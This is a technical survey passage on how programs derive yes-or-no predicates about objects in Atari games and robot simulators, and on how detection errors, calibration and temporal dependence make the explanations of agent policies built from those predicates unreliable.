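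Whether two objects count as "near" depends on the limit and on which points the program measures between. The centres of the ball and the paddle are 39.8 pixels apart, and the closest points of their boxes are √(34² + 12²) ≈ 36.1 pixels apart, so both distances exceed the limit of 30. If the paddle stays still, the distance between the boxes drops below 30 in two frames, but the distance between the centres takes three, because it is still 30.08 after two. The difference is much greater for large objects, since a person can touch a long table while standing metres from its centre. In a moving scene, time may be the better measure. At 4 pixels per frame the ball is nine frames away, but at 12 pixels per frame it would be only three frames away from the same position.

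Distances in pixels also depend on the size of the image. Many Atari agents receive frames shrunk from 160 × 210 pixels to 84 × 84 and converted to greyscale. Shrinking multiplies horizontal distances by 0.525 and vertical ones by 0.4, so the gap between the centres becomes √(18.9² + 6.8²) ≈ 20.1 pixels, and "near" would now be true if the limit stayed at 30. The designer therefore has to state the image size along with the limit. A filter that works on the original frames also uses colours that the policy never receives, so finding the ball this way doesn't establish that the policy can find it.

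For a hidden object, the program can report "unknown", repeat the last position it measured, or extrapolate. If the ball vanished in the third frame, the program would report no position, (104, 63) or (108, 66), respectively. A description of what the frame shows should use "unknown". The extrapolated position is a better guess about where the ball actually is, but the description should mark it as a guess. The program also has to distinguish a ball that has flickered from one that has left play after a point, because the latter has no position to extrapolate.

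### Labels from inside the simulator

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program with access to it can read positions directly instead of computing them from pixels. This requires no labeled examples, but someone has to write the test for each predicate.

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of this kind to train robots in simulated kitchens. A language model splits a command into steps, such as opening a lunch box and putting an apple in it, and a fixed procedure turns each step into a predicate. The robot earns a reward the first time each predicate becomes true, provided it has already completed the steps that must come first.

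| Phrase | The predicate is true when |
|---|---|
| place an object in or on a receptacle | the object is inside the receptacle or rests on it |
| grasp an object | the gripper holds the object, or has held it earlier |
| open or close a door or drawer | the door or drawer passes the benchmark's threshold |
| turn an appliance on or off, or press a button | the control reaches the required setting |
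| do something for a while | the simulator's timer for the activity reaches a threshold |

Once the test for "grasp" becomes true, it stays true. This suits a reward that the robot can earn only once, but it describes the current state poorly, because "the robot is holding the straw" would remain true after the robot had dropped it. An explanation needs a version of the predicate that can become false again.

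Yin and colleagues also drop predicates that are already true at the start, duplicate another predicate, or don't reliably indicate progress. They then replay 100 demonstrations of each task and remove predicates that become true too rarely to time, or that depend on something the replay fails to reproduce. They leave out "approach the box" before these steps because they found it hard to define a reliable yes-or-no test for it. "Near" has the same problem, which access to the simulator doesn't solve.

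Access also does not determine exactly when a predicate should become true. Yin and colleagues kept the same list of steps but replaced 78 of the 80 tests with ones that became true earlier in the same movement, for example partway through a grasp. The robot's success rate fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. Each figure is an average of three evaluations with a standard deviation of about one point, so evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The figures do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

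Atari games are harder to read, because the console's 128 bytes of memory come without a description of what each byte means. To decode them, Delfosse and colleagues had agents and people play while the colour filter tracked the objects. They then looked for correlations between each byte and the objects' properties. They also changed individual bytes and watched how the screen changed. A byte rarely holds a plain coordinate. In River Raid, for example, you have to add an offset to the stored value to get the player's position.

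Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours, and it keeps track of objects that flicker or overlap. To check the decoding, Delfosse and colleagues compared its output with the colour filter's over 500 frames of play in each game. The two methods agreed with an average F1 of 93.9% over seven games, and 94.3% in Pong. These figures understate the memory reader's accuracy, because an object that is in memory but hidden on the screen counts as an error. In Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts blink and overlap, F1 was 87.4%.

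When simulator labels fail, it is typically because they don't match what the agent receives. After some events, such as the player's death, the picture freezes and objects disappear from it for a few frames while they are still in memory. A predicate computed from memory can then be true of the game while no observation supports it.

Newer environments remove the need for decoding. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, with object lists built in. This helps with agents trained in the new games, but a researcher studying an agent trained in an original game still needs the decoded memory or the screen. A robot outside the simulator has no such memory to read.

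### Detecting objects in the image

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes. The colour filter is a detector with handwritten rules. It needs no labelled images, but it works only when colours and regions identify objects. A learned detector can handle more varied scenes. Delfosse and colleagues compared their memory reader with SPACE and SPOC, two neural networks that learn to find objects without labelled boxes.

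| Game | SPACE, F1 (%) | SPOC, F1 (%) | Memory reader, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

Small objects are the main difficulty. An Atari ball covers only a few pixels, and a network can miss it or merge it with the background. The two networks date from 2020 and 2022, so their scores don't reliably indicate how well current detectors perform.

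The measure is also lenient for the paddle game. The comparison between the memory reader and the colour filter counts a position as correct if it is within 5 pixels. The ball moves √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels per frame, so a method that always reported the ball's previous position would pass. An F1 score with this tolerance shows whether a detector finds the ball, but is a poor guide to whether the positions are accurate enough to compute a velocity. Small errors in position can also reverse some predicates.

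General-purpose segmentation models, which mark the exact pixels that belong to an object, reduce the labelling to a few annotated frames. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies two of them, SAM2 and Cutie, to Atari games. It reports that 64 × 64 pixel images lose important details of objects, while high-resolution masks need much more memory and computation. At 64 × 64, a 3 × 3 pixel ball shrinks to about 1.2 × 0.9 pixels, which leaves almost nothing to segment.

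Some researchers want to use the extracted objects both to describe the policy and as its input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) points out that the extractor then needs its own training before the agent can start learning, which adds computation and makes the system harder to adapt.

### Letting a language model write the extractor

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extracts objects without handwritten filters or labelled boxes. The system plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player sees a coloured grid and must work out the rules and the goal. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Python program that converts each picture into object records, each with an identity, a type, a position, and properties such as colour, rotation and visibility.

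The extractor receives the new picture together with the previous records, so it can keep an object in the list while another object covers it. Courtis and colleagues limit this to hidden facts that the history fully determines, which is reasonable because the games contain no randomness. In a game with random events, the program would need to keep several possible positions and their probabilities.

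To find out what an action changed, the system matches the records from before and after it. It first pairs records that have the same name and position, then pairs the remaining records that share a name. Any object left unpaired has appeared or disappeared. The first rule works well for walls and other fixed objects, but it can confuse identical objects that move in a line. Suppose two balls are at (100, 60) and (104, 63), and each moves by (+4, +3). One frame later they are at (104, 63) and (108, 66). The system pairs the leading ball's old record with the trailing ball's new one because their positions match. It then wrongly finds that one ball stood still and the other moved by (+8, +6), even though all the recorded positions are correct.

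The system has no labelled examples for checking its extractor, so a second program predicts the next state from the extracted records, and the system compares the prediction with what happens. When they differ, the language model revises the extractor or the rules of the game. A program could evade this check by classifying any part of the screen that causes mismatches as a timer to be ignored. Courtis and colleagues therefore allow only a straight strip at most two cells wide to be ignored. A program that passes every check is still only known to fit the events recorded so far.

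The full system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the 25 public games from 1.5% to 78.4%. This score measures how efficiently the system plays compared with people. Because it also depends on planning and exploration, it is only indirect evidence that the extraction is good.

Courtis and colleagues' system counts the outcomes of each action for each type of object in each context. In one of their examples, a player tries to move right ten times, moves six times and stays put four times. The outcomes are mixed because the description lacks the predicate "there is a wall to the right", but they note that matching errors and hidden objects can produce the same mixture. So when a policy appears to take different actions under one description, it is worth checking the tracker before adding a predicate.

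### Training a classifier on labelled examples

A classifier can predict predicates directly from an observation, without bounding boxes or coordinates. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a neural network as the labelling function. The network has one output for each predicate and is trained to match the recorded labels.

The researchers tested it in two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects, and its five predicates indicate whether the agent is at something red, green, blue, triangular or circular. The training data came from 5,000 runs of 100 steps in which the agent moved at random. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. Its 11 predicates indicate which drawers are open, which boxes the gripper is lifting, and which box is in which drawer. For its training data, the researchers steered the robot by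 hand for 350 runs.

These datasets are small for a system that follows instructions, but 5,000 runs of 100 steps still make 500,000 labelled states. A handwritten function labelled them. Li and colleagues suggest that people could do this instead, which would be a lot of work at this scale. The inputs were also easier than camera images, since GeoGrid's images encode the colour and shape in each cell and DrawerWorld supplies the positions of the objects and the gripper as numbers.

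The data can be limited because the network learns each predicate separately. It must include enough reds, greens and triangles for the network to recognise them, but it doesn't need an example of every task. To define a task, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one", Li and colleagues combine the predicates in a reward machine, a small set of rules that gives rewards according to which predicates have held so far. An agent then learns the task from rewards computed with the network's labels, and the researchers score it with the true labels.

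| GeoGrid task | Score with learned predicates | Score with a network that predicts rewards directly |
|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a required colour order | 0.94 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order and avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 |

The second network learned from the same runs, but it had few successes to learn from because random movement rarely completed a whole task. In DrawerWorld, no training run involved handling more than one box for long, but the learned predicates could define a task that required picking up all three. The robot scored 0.61 out of 1 on a different task, which was to reveal the green box if it was in a closed drawer and then lift it.

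Li and colleagues evaluate the labelling function through these scores and do not report an accuracy for each predicate. The scores are still informative, because an agent that learns from a faulty labelling function has an incentive to seek out the states that the function mislabels, and would then score low under the true labels. This evidently didn't happen much in GeoGrid. The DrawerWorld result is harder to interpret, because a robot can fail at a task even when the labels are correct.

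For a labelling function used in explanations, accuracy for each predicate would be more useful, but plain accuracy can mislead when a predicate is rarely true. Two of GeoGrid's 64 cells contain something red. If the agent visited all cells equally often, a classifier that always answered "not at a red object" would be right about 97% of the time. Its F1 score for "at a red object" would be 0, because it would never detect one.

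A classifier also learns the conventions used to label its training data. If the labels for the paddle game used a limit of 30 pixels for "near", the network would learn roughly that limit, but the limit would not be written down anywhere in it. A classifier that receives one frame at a time cannot learn "descending", however many examples it is trained on. Classifiers are most likely to fail in states unlike their training data, and because they don't output a box around the ball, a reader has little chance of spotting the cause.

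### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. To use one as a labelling function, a program gives it a frame and a question such as "Is the ball above the paddle?" A designer can add a predicate by writing a new question, and needs labelled examples only to check the answers.

Measurements of how well this works vary widely. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were nearly perfect on WhatsUp, a test in which the model chooses the caption with the right preposition for a picture. The paper concludes that current models have largely solved basic spatial relations in a single image.

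*SpatialChain* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of 314 questions about "left of" and 83% of 327 about "right of", compared with 93% for "in front of". The paper suggests that a model can often guess "in front of" from the objects' names and how they usually appear together, whereas it has to look at the image to judge left and right. The test set favours complex examples, which may explain much of the difference from WhatsUp. It contains only 12 examples of "above" and four of "below", too few to estimate how well a model would label the paddle game's most important predicate.

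Motion appears to be harder. In *LRR-Bench*, Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025) generated artificial images to test position, movement and rotation. People were nearly perfect on every task, but models matched them only on the two simplest, and even the best models scored close to zero on several others. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could find the object that a phrase describes, and reported low average accuracy for phrases about movement. Newer models may handle motion better than those tested in 2025, but near-perfect scores on left and right in a still picture are not evidence of that.

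The same paper found that models often failed on negated relations, such as an object that is *not* to the left of another. A labelling function can avoid this problem by always asking the positive question and reversing the answer in code. The paper also found that vision-language models did relatively better on vague relations such as closeness, while models trained specifically for the task did better on geometric ones such as "left of". This suggests computing "above" from coordinates and using a vision-language model for relations that are hard to write as a formula.

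*StructRL* makes a rare comparison between labels from a simulator and judgements from images. Yin and colleagues trained two robot-control models on a set of tabletop tasks, once with rewards from simulator predicates and once with rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from video frames. Both models succeeded in 90.6% of attempts before this training. Their success rates rose to 96.6% and 96.2% with simulator predicates, and to 94.2% and 93.0% with Robometer. Robometer gives a single progress score instead of separate predicates, so the gap may reflect the form of the reward as well as errors in reading the images.

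A vision-language model adds little in the paddle game. The colour filter and a subtraction give the ball's velocity directly, while a model would have to detect a 4-pixel shift between two frames to answer "Is the ball approaching?" It is more useful in scenes without fixed colours or accessible memory, and for predicates such as "the table looks ready for dinner", for which a designer would struggle to write a test.

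## How detection errors corrupt a single description

When the positions are correct, the program describes the two frames as, "The ball is above the paddle and coming down towards it, and its path ends below the paddle." But every method of finding the ball sometimes fails, and a wrong description reads just as smoothly as a correct one.

### Where the errors come from

| Source | What goes wrong | Resulting sentence |
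|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The program measures the ball at y = 62 and then 61, instead of 60 and 63 | "The ball is above the paddle and going up." |
| Missed detection | The program finds no ball and treats every predicate about it as false | "The ball is not above the paddle." |
| False detection | The program takes a speck at (90, 120) for the ball | "The ball is below the paddle." |
| Swapped identities | The program confuses the agent's paddle (y = 80) with the opponent's (y = 60) | "The ball is below the agent's paddle." |
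| Occlusion | Something hides the ball for six frames while it drops to y = 81, and the program keeps repeating y = 63 | "The ball is above the paddle." |
| Unfamiliar scene | The game's colours change, and the colour filter picks out a digit of the score in every frame | "The ball is above the paddle and standing still." |

The second row depends on a convention in many robot systems, which treat any fact not known to be true as false (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026, *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*). This turns a failure to see something into a claim that it isn't there. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of a driving assistant that misses a stop sign and reports "I don't see a stop sign", which is safer than "there is no stop sign".

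A better detector won't solve every case of occlusion. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) gives a robot the predicate "the hand is empty" directly, because none of the robot's cameras can see the hand consistently.

Vision-language models add errors that have little to do with measurement. Erol sorts the wrong answers of two small models into three main types. A model can miss a prominent object, recognise the object but get its colour or action wrong, or give an answer typical of such scenes regardless of the picture. The second type was the most common in answers to questions about pictures, although the language model that sorted the errors saw only the text. In the paddle game, an example of the third type might be "the ball is heading for the agent's paddle", which would be right about half the time.

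### The chance that a predicate flips

Suppose a predicate is true when some quantity exceeds a limit, and the true value is m away from that limit. The measured value has a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The predicate flips if the error points towards the limit and is larger than m, which has probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probability is 50% at the limit itself, 16% one standard deviation away, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three.

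A program often combines several measurements. If it computes w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … from heights whose errors are independent and each have standard deviation σ, the error in the result has standard deviation σ√(w₁² + w₂² + …).

In the paddle game, suppose the error in the ball's height has a standard deviation of 2 pixels in each frame, and the program knows the horizontal positions and the paddle's height exactly. The vertical velocity is y₂ − y₁, so its standard deviation is 2√2 ≈ 2.8. The height on arrival, nine frames later, is y₂ + 9(y₂ − y₁) = 10y₂ − 9y₁, with a standard deviation of 2√(100 + 81) ≈ 26.9.

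| Predicate | Computed from | Distance from limit | Standard deviation | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | latest height | 17 | 2 | practically 0 |
| descending | two adjacent frames | 3 | 2.8 | 14% |
| path ends below the paddle | two adjacent frames | 10 | 26.9 | 36% |
| descending | frames four steps apart | 12 | 2.8 | 0.001% |
| path ends below the paddle | frames four steps apart | 10 | 7.9 | 10% |

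Extrapolating over nine frames multiplies any error in the velocity by nine, so noise does the most damage to the predicate that removed three quarters of the uncertainty about the policy's action.

"Above" is reliable in this frame, but five frames later the ball will be at y = 78, only 2 pixels above the paddle's centre, and the predicate will be wrong 16% of the time. Errors are most common when positions are close to a predicate's limit, which a detector's average accuracy doesn't show. "Near" can't falsely become true here, because the horizontal gap of 36 pixels exceeds the limit of 30.

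The last two rows compare the latest height with the one four frames earlier, when the ball was at y = 51. The arrival height is then 3.25 times the new height minus 2.25 times the old one, and the chance of error falls from 36% to 10%. Fitting a straight line through all five heights lowers the chance of error to 8%.

Comparing positions four frames apart delays the correct speed estimate after a bounce. Suppose the ball rises at 3 pixels per frame, hits the upper wall and comes down at the same speed. One frame later, comparing adjacent frames already shows the ball moving down, but the four-frame comparison still shows it rising, because it is 6 pixels higher than it was four frames earlier. The four-frame comparison shows no vertical motion after two frames, half the true speed after three, and the correct speed after four. If the ball arrives in nine frames, this delay takes up nearly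 half the time available.

An error of two pixels may be optimistic for an Atari detector. Delfosse and colleagues simulated realistic detection by adding an error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis and dropping 5% of detections. If the program used adjacent frames, 3 pixels of vertical error would make "descending" wrong 24% of the time and "path ends below the paddle" wrong 40% of the time. Yet neural-network agents trained on these noisy positions learned policies comparable to the originals in every game except Kangaroo. An agent can undo a bad move because its policy chooses again at every frame, but an error in a description of a single frame remains.

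### Several predicates in one sentence

If a description contains five predicates, each correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole description is correct about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten predicates, this falls to about 60%.

Errors in different predicates are often correlated because the predicates share measurements. When noise makes the ball appear to rise, its predicted path will almost certainly end above the paddle. With adjacent frames, "descending" and "path ends below the paddle" are therefore both correct 64% of the time, whereas multiplying their separate rates would give 55%. So fewer descriptions contain an error than if errors were independent, but the faulty ones tend to contain several errors that agree with each other. For example, "the ball is rising and will pass above the paddle" contains no contradiction that would alert a reader to the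 errors.

Azran and colleagues calculate the probability of a whole state description by multiplying together p for each predicate that is true in the description and 1 − p for each that is false. They then set the probability of impossible combinations to zero and rescale the rest. In the paddle game, a ball that is above the paddle and rising cannot end up below it without a bounce, so a rule could exclude that combination of three predicates. Such rules cover only the dependencies in the task model, so Azran and colleagues call the product an approximation.

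The effect is easier to see in long tasks. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a vision-language model judges predicates from images and a planning program relies on the answers. An attempt could require up to 120 judgements, and a single wrong one could prevent success. Even if each judgement were 99% reliable and independent of the others, all 120 would be right in only about 30% of attempts.

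These systems solved 46% of tasks in a world of coloured blocks and 5% in a simulated household. In the blocks world, the stronger models judged "left of", "right of" and "on" almost perfectly. In the household, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on "next to", "open" and "reachable". The robot also saw only part of the room, so inaccurate predicates don't fully explain the lower success rate.

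Merler and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the kind of error. When the model wrongly classified an action's requirements as unmet, the planner could reach a dead end. When it wrongly classified them as met, the robot kept attempting something impossible. In an explanation, the first error gives a false reason for the failure ("the drawer was out of reach"), and the second leaves the failure unexplained.

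### Rare conditions

A detector can be right in 95% of frames and still be wrong most of the times it reports that a predicate is true. This happens, for example, if touching(ball, paddle) is true in 2% of frames and the detector recognises 95% of contacts (its sensitivity) but also reports contact in 5% of the other frames.

| In 10,000 frames | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball touches paddle | 190 | 10 | 200 |
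| Ball does not touch paddle | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms (28%) are correct. When the detector raises no alarm, it is right 99.9% of the time. "The ball is touching the paddle" is therefore much less reliable than "the ball is not touching the paddle", although both come from the same detector.

Catching more contacts barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. A sensitivity of 100% would raise it to only 29%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% would raise it to about 91%. Requiring two alarms in a row also removes many false alarms if errors are independent from frame to frame, but they often aren't. This requirement would also miss any contact that lasts only one frame.

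This matters for explanations because people tend to ask about unusual events, and the predicates that describe such events are usually rare.

### Calibrated probabilities

A detector can output a probability instead of true or false. It is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in new settings, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8, which should be correct about 80% of the time. Calibrated scores take the base rate into account, so the 680 alarms would have an average score of 0.28, and a reader would know not to trust them.

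A detector can be calibrated without being informative. If contact occurs in 2% of frames, a detector that gives "touching" a probability of 0.02 in every frame is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish frames with contact from frames without it.

Engineers usually calibrate a detector after training. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide the detector's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. The method assumes that these examples resemble the scenes the detector will process later. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, calibration often fails when the scenes differ from the examples. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary between types of object or parts of the image, so a single constant cannot correct it.

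Several recent studies tested confidence scores under changed conditions. One of them, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), covers detectors that locate objects around a car from cameras or laser scanners. The researchers calibrated the detectors on ordinary street scenes and tested them with ten kinds of sensor corruption at three levels of severity. Their method also measures how far each detection departs from the calibration data, and they report that it beat classic calibration methods on ordinary and corrupted scenes. The corrupted scenes were degraded versions of the same dataset, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar places or objects.

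*VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability that a robot will complete its task. Its estimates remained useful when the researchers changed the objects, camera, lighting or layout, but only after they recalibrated the method for each altered set of tests. This recalibration needs labelled examples, which a robot that enters a new room without warning does not have. Even after recalibration, the method seems to have assigned very high confidence to a few attempts that failed when the lighting or the meaning of the task changed.

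Vision-language models can be badly calibrated even on ordinary photographs. Erol asked a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2,000 questions about pictures and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the words it produced. The model answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, but its confidence was nearly constant at about 0.999, so no confidence cut-off could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This 2025 model is small, and the result may not apply to larger ones.

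Training can improve confidence scores, but perhaps not for the right reason. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to rate their confidence in what they see separately from their confidence in their reasoning. It reports that most confident wrong answers came from visual hallucination, where the model describes something the picture doesn't show. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined one of these trained models by varying parts of the reasoning that led to its answer. The model's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 64–73% of cases before training and 70–79% after. Such a score might be right on average but still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is based on the picture.

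### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

A good player keeps the paddle almost level with the ball, so a detection error of 2 pixels would make the description switch randomly between "above" and "not above", with "above" true in about half the frames.

Using two thresholds prevents most of these switches. The program could turn "above" on when the ball is at least 4 pixels higher than the paddle, turn it off when the ball is at least 4 pixels lower, and otherwise keep the previous value. While the ball and paddle are level, a switch then requires an error of at least two standard deviations in one direction, which has a 2.3% chance of happening in each frame, or about once in 44 frames.

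But "above" no longer has a fixed meaning. A ball 3 pixels below the paddle's centre can count as "above" if it came from above, and as "not above" if it came from below. Someone who sees only the current frame cannot tell which applies. The method also doesn't correct persistent errors, such as when a detector always places the ball 5 pixels too high.

### Declining to report

A program can also leave out a predicate that isn't probable enough. Suppose it reports only predicates that are at least 90% probable. If the measured positions happen to be exactly right, it predicts from two adjacent frames that the ball will arrive at y = 90. Given the possible measurement error, and with no other information about the ball's path, the probability that the path ends below the paddle is 64%, so the program should leave that predicate out. With frames four steps apart, the probability is 89.7%, which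 is still just below the threshold. The program could then report only that the ball is above the paddle and coming down towards it.

Predictions made later are more accurate because there are fewer frames left to extrapolate. Three frames before the ball arrives, even a prediction from adjacent frames is right 84% of the time.

A program that queries a vision-language model has to allow an answer for cases where the image doesn't show whether a predicate is true. Azran and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to divide its probability evenly between "true" and "false" in these cases, because models are mostly trained on questions whose answers are in the picture. They therefore allow a third answer, "null". If "null" is the most probable answer, they set the predicate's probability to 0.5. Otherwise they divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false".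 *Seeing is Believing* (2025) uses three categories for the same purpose: known to be true, known to be false, and unknown. Both methods still depend on the model to identify when the image doesn't show the answer.

Azran and colleagues' robot can keep several descriptions instead of declining. It collects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then looks for a plan that works under all of them. For example, if a bowl may be in a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first. It solved 87% of the simple household tasks, 57% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones. A system that used the same vision-language model but accepted its most likely answers as fact solved 40%, 21% and 0%. The percentages are consistent with totals of only 15, 14 and 9 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

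Explanations gain less from this approach. If five independent predicates are each 95% likely to be correct, the most likely description has a probability of 77%. Reaching a combined probability of at least 90% takes four more descriptions, each with a different predicate reversed. All five descriptions then agree on only one predicate, so a program that reported only what they agreed on would leave out most of a fairly reliable description.

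The policy's choice often changes when a quantity is close to its limit, so a cautious program that declines to describe such cases will also leave out many of the decisions that people most want explained.

### From the classifier's confidence to the explanation's confidence

*Bridging the Gap* propagates the uncertainty of individual predicates to the explanation built from them. One kind of explanation in the paper is a precondition, a predicate that must be true before an action can succeed. For example, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can move left only if there is no skull on its left. To find a precondition, the program samples states in which the action works and checks which predicates are true in all of them.

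With perfect classifiers, a single state in which the action works and the predicate is false would rule out the predicate as a requirement for the action. Real classifiers make mistakes, so a single error can rule out a true requirement. The classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge had an average accuracy of 99.72%, but at that rate the chance of at least one error in 500 independent samples is about 75%. The researchers found that missed detections eliminated the true requirement and sometimes left no candidates.

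They therefore treat each classifier output as noisy evidence. Let q be the share of states in which the predicate is true, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Under the paper's assumption that a predicate the action doesn't require is as common among the sampled states as elsewhere, each sample multiplies the odds that it is a requirement by one of two factors:

- classifier reports true: s / [sq + f(1 − q)]
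- classifier reports false: (1 − s) / [(1 − s)q + (1 − f)(1 − q)]

With q = 0.2, s = 0.95, f = 0.05 and even starting odds, a "false" multiplies the odds by 0.065, so the probability that the predicate is a requirement drops from 50% to 6%. Each "true" multiplies the odds by 4.13, and two of them bring the probability back to 53%, so a single mistake no longer decides whether the predicate is a requirement.

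A predicate that is true almost everywhere provides little evidence, because it would be true in most samples whether or not the action needed it. In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the confidence in the explanations was only about 0.5, although all of them were correct and the program had ruled out the other candidates. So the confidence doesn't simply measure how often the explanations are right.

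The calculation needs the classifier's error rates. In the derivation, the researchers take these from the classifier's own confidence. They acknowledge that this assumes the confidence is accurate, and accept the assumption because no other measure is available. For Montezuma's Revenge, they used error rates from a test set, which assumes instead that new states resemble the test set.

Suppose unfamiliar lighting lowers the real sensitivity to 80% while the program still assumes 95%. After two missed detections in a row, the correct probability that the predicate is a requirement is about 6%, but the program calculates 0.4%. The researchers discard any candidate below 1%, so they would drop a true requirement from the search.

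In *Bridging the Gap*, the system gives an explanation only when its confidence exceeds a minimum set by the people responsible for it. The paper suggests basing this minimum on the harm a wrong explanation would do, including lost trust. If a correct explanation has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −4, explaining is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.8. This rule also assumes that the confidence is accurate, since an inflated confidence can pass the minimum when the true one would not.

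### Errors that the agent shares

The noisy heights of 62 and 61 make the ball appear to rise by 1 pixel per frame and arrive at y = 52, well above the paddle. This error can explain different things depending on whether the policy received the same numbers.

Suppose only the describing program used the faulty detections, while the policy worked directly from the frames and correctly moved the paddle down. The program would report that the paddle moved down although the ball's path ended above it, and a reader would wrongly blame the policy.

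Suppose that the policy receives its positions from the same detector, moves the paddle up, and misses the ball. "The paddle moved up because the detected path ended above it" is a good explanation of the mistake, even though the real path ended below. If exact heights from the game's memory replaced the noisy ones, the description would be true but would no longer explain why the paddle moved up. An error can explain a mistaken action only if it was in the information that the agent acted on.

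Azran and colleagues describe a case in which a robot has to put a book on a shelf and a radio stands behind its gripper. The vision-language model confuses the radio with the book and reports that the gripper is holding the book, so the planner sends the robot to the shelf. "The robot went to the shelf because its vision system reported that it was holding the book" explains the trip. If a separate program had made the same error after the fact, the error would not explain the trip because it would have had no effect on what the robot did.

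Someone describing an agent therefore needs to know where its inputs come from. For the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on noisy positions, the describing program should read the logged positions, because adding noise again would produce different errors. An ordinary image-based policy has no such log. If the game fails to draw the ball in a frame, the ball is missing from the input to both the policy and a detector. If the detector mistakes a digit for the ball, however, the policy may be unaffected. Even when both make errors in the same frame, the causes may differ.

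Improving the describing program can also make its descriptions differ from what the agent perceives. Delfosse and colleagues suggest making their agents more robust with Kalman filters, which combine each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. If only the describing program has such a filter, it will report steadier ball positions than the ones the policy reacts to. The same mismatch occurs when a program explains a move afterwards and uses later frames to work out the ball's path. It will be right about the ball more often, but the policy didn't have those frames when it chose the move.

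## How errors persist when a description depends on the past

A program can determine from one frame whether the ball is above the paddle, and from two whether it is descending. But the current frames don't show whether "the paddle has returned the ball since the serve" is true, so the program has to store a record of any earlier contact. An error in the ball's height lasts only until the next measurement, but if the program records a contact that never happened, the description stays wrong until the rally ends.

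Small error rates also matter more when a predicate depends on many past frames, because an error in any one of them can make it wrong. The contact detector described earlier raises a false alarm in 5% of frames without contact. Suppose the program sets "has returned the ball" to true at the first alarm. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in n frames without contact is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 frames and 87% after 40. The ball moves 56 pixels to the right in 14 frames, so the predicate would often become true before the ball first reached the paddle.

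### Tracking progress with a reward machine

A reward machine, the kind of rule set that defined the GeoGrid tasks, is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task. Researchers call its stages "states", but "stage" avoids confusion with the state of the environment. At each step, the machine takes in the set of true predicates, moves to another stage or stays in the current one, and outputs a reward. Formally, it has a set of stages U with a starting stage, a set of final stages F, a function δ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F that gives the next stage, and a function r: U × 2^P → ℝ that gives the reward.

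The main example in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* is a robot on a grid that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The reward machine for this task has three stages.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gold yet | the robot digs up gold | gold collected | 0 |
| no gold yet | the robot reaches the depot | finished | 0 |
| gold collected | the robot reaches the depot | finished | 1 |

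The robot's position alone isn't enough to choose an action. Next to the depot, the robot should go in if it has gold and turn back if it doesn't. The stage shows whether it has gold, and a program can turn this information into the sentence "the robot has collected the gold".

The robot can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Four cells on the right of the grid contain gold and two others contain pyrite, but the robot has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell. For one of the pyrite cells, the estimate is 0.6. The robot therefore can't be sure which stage it is in.

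The paper proves that this task is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden state includes the machine's stage. It also proves that the choice of detector doesn't change the best possible behaviour, because the detector uses observations and actions that the robot already has. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn.

### Three ways to track the stage

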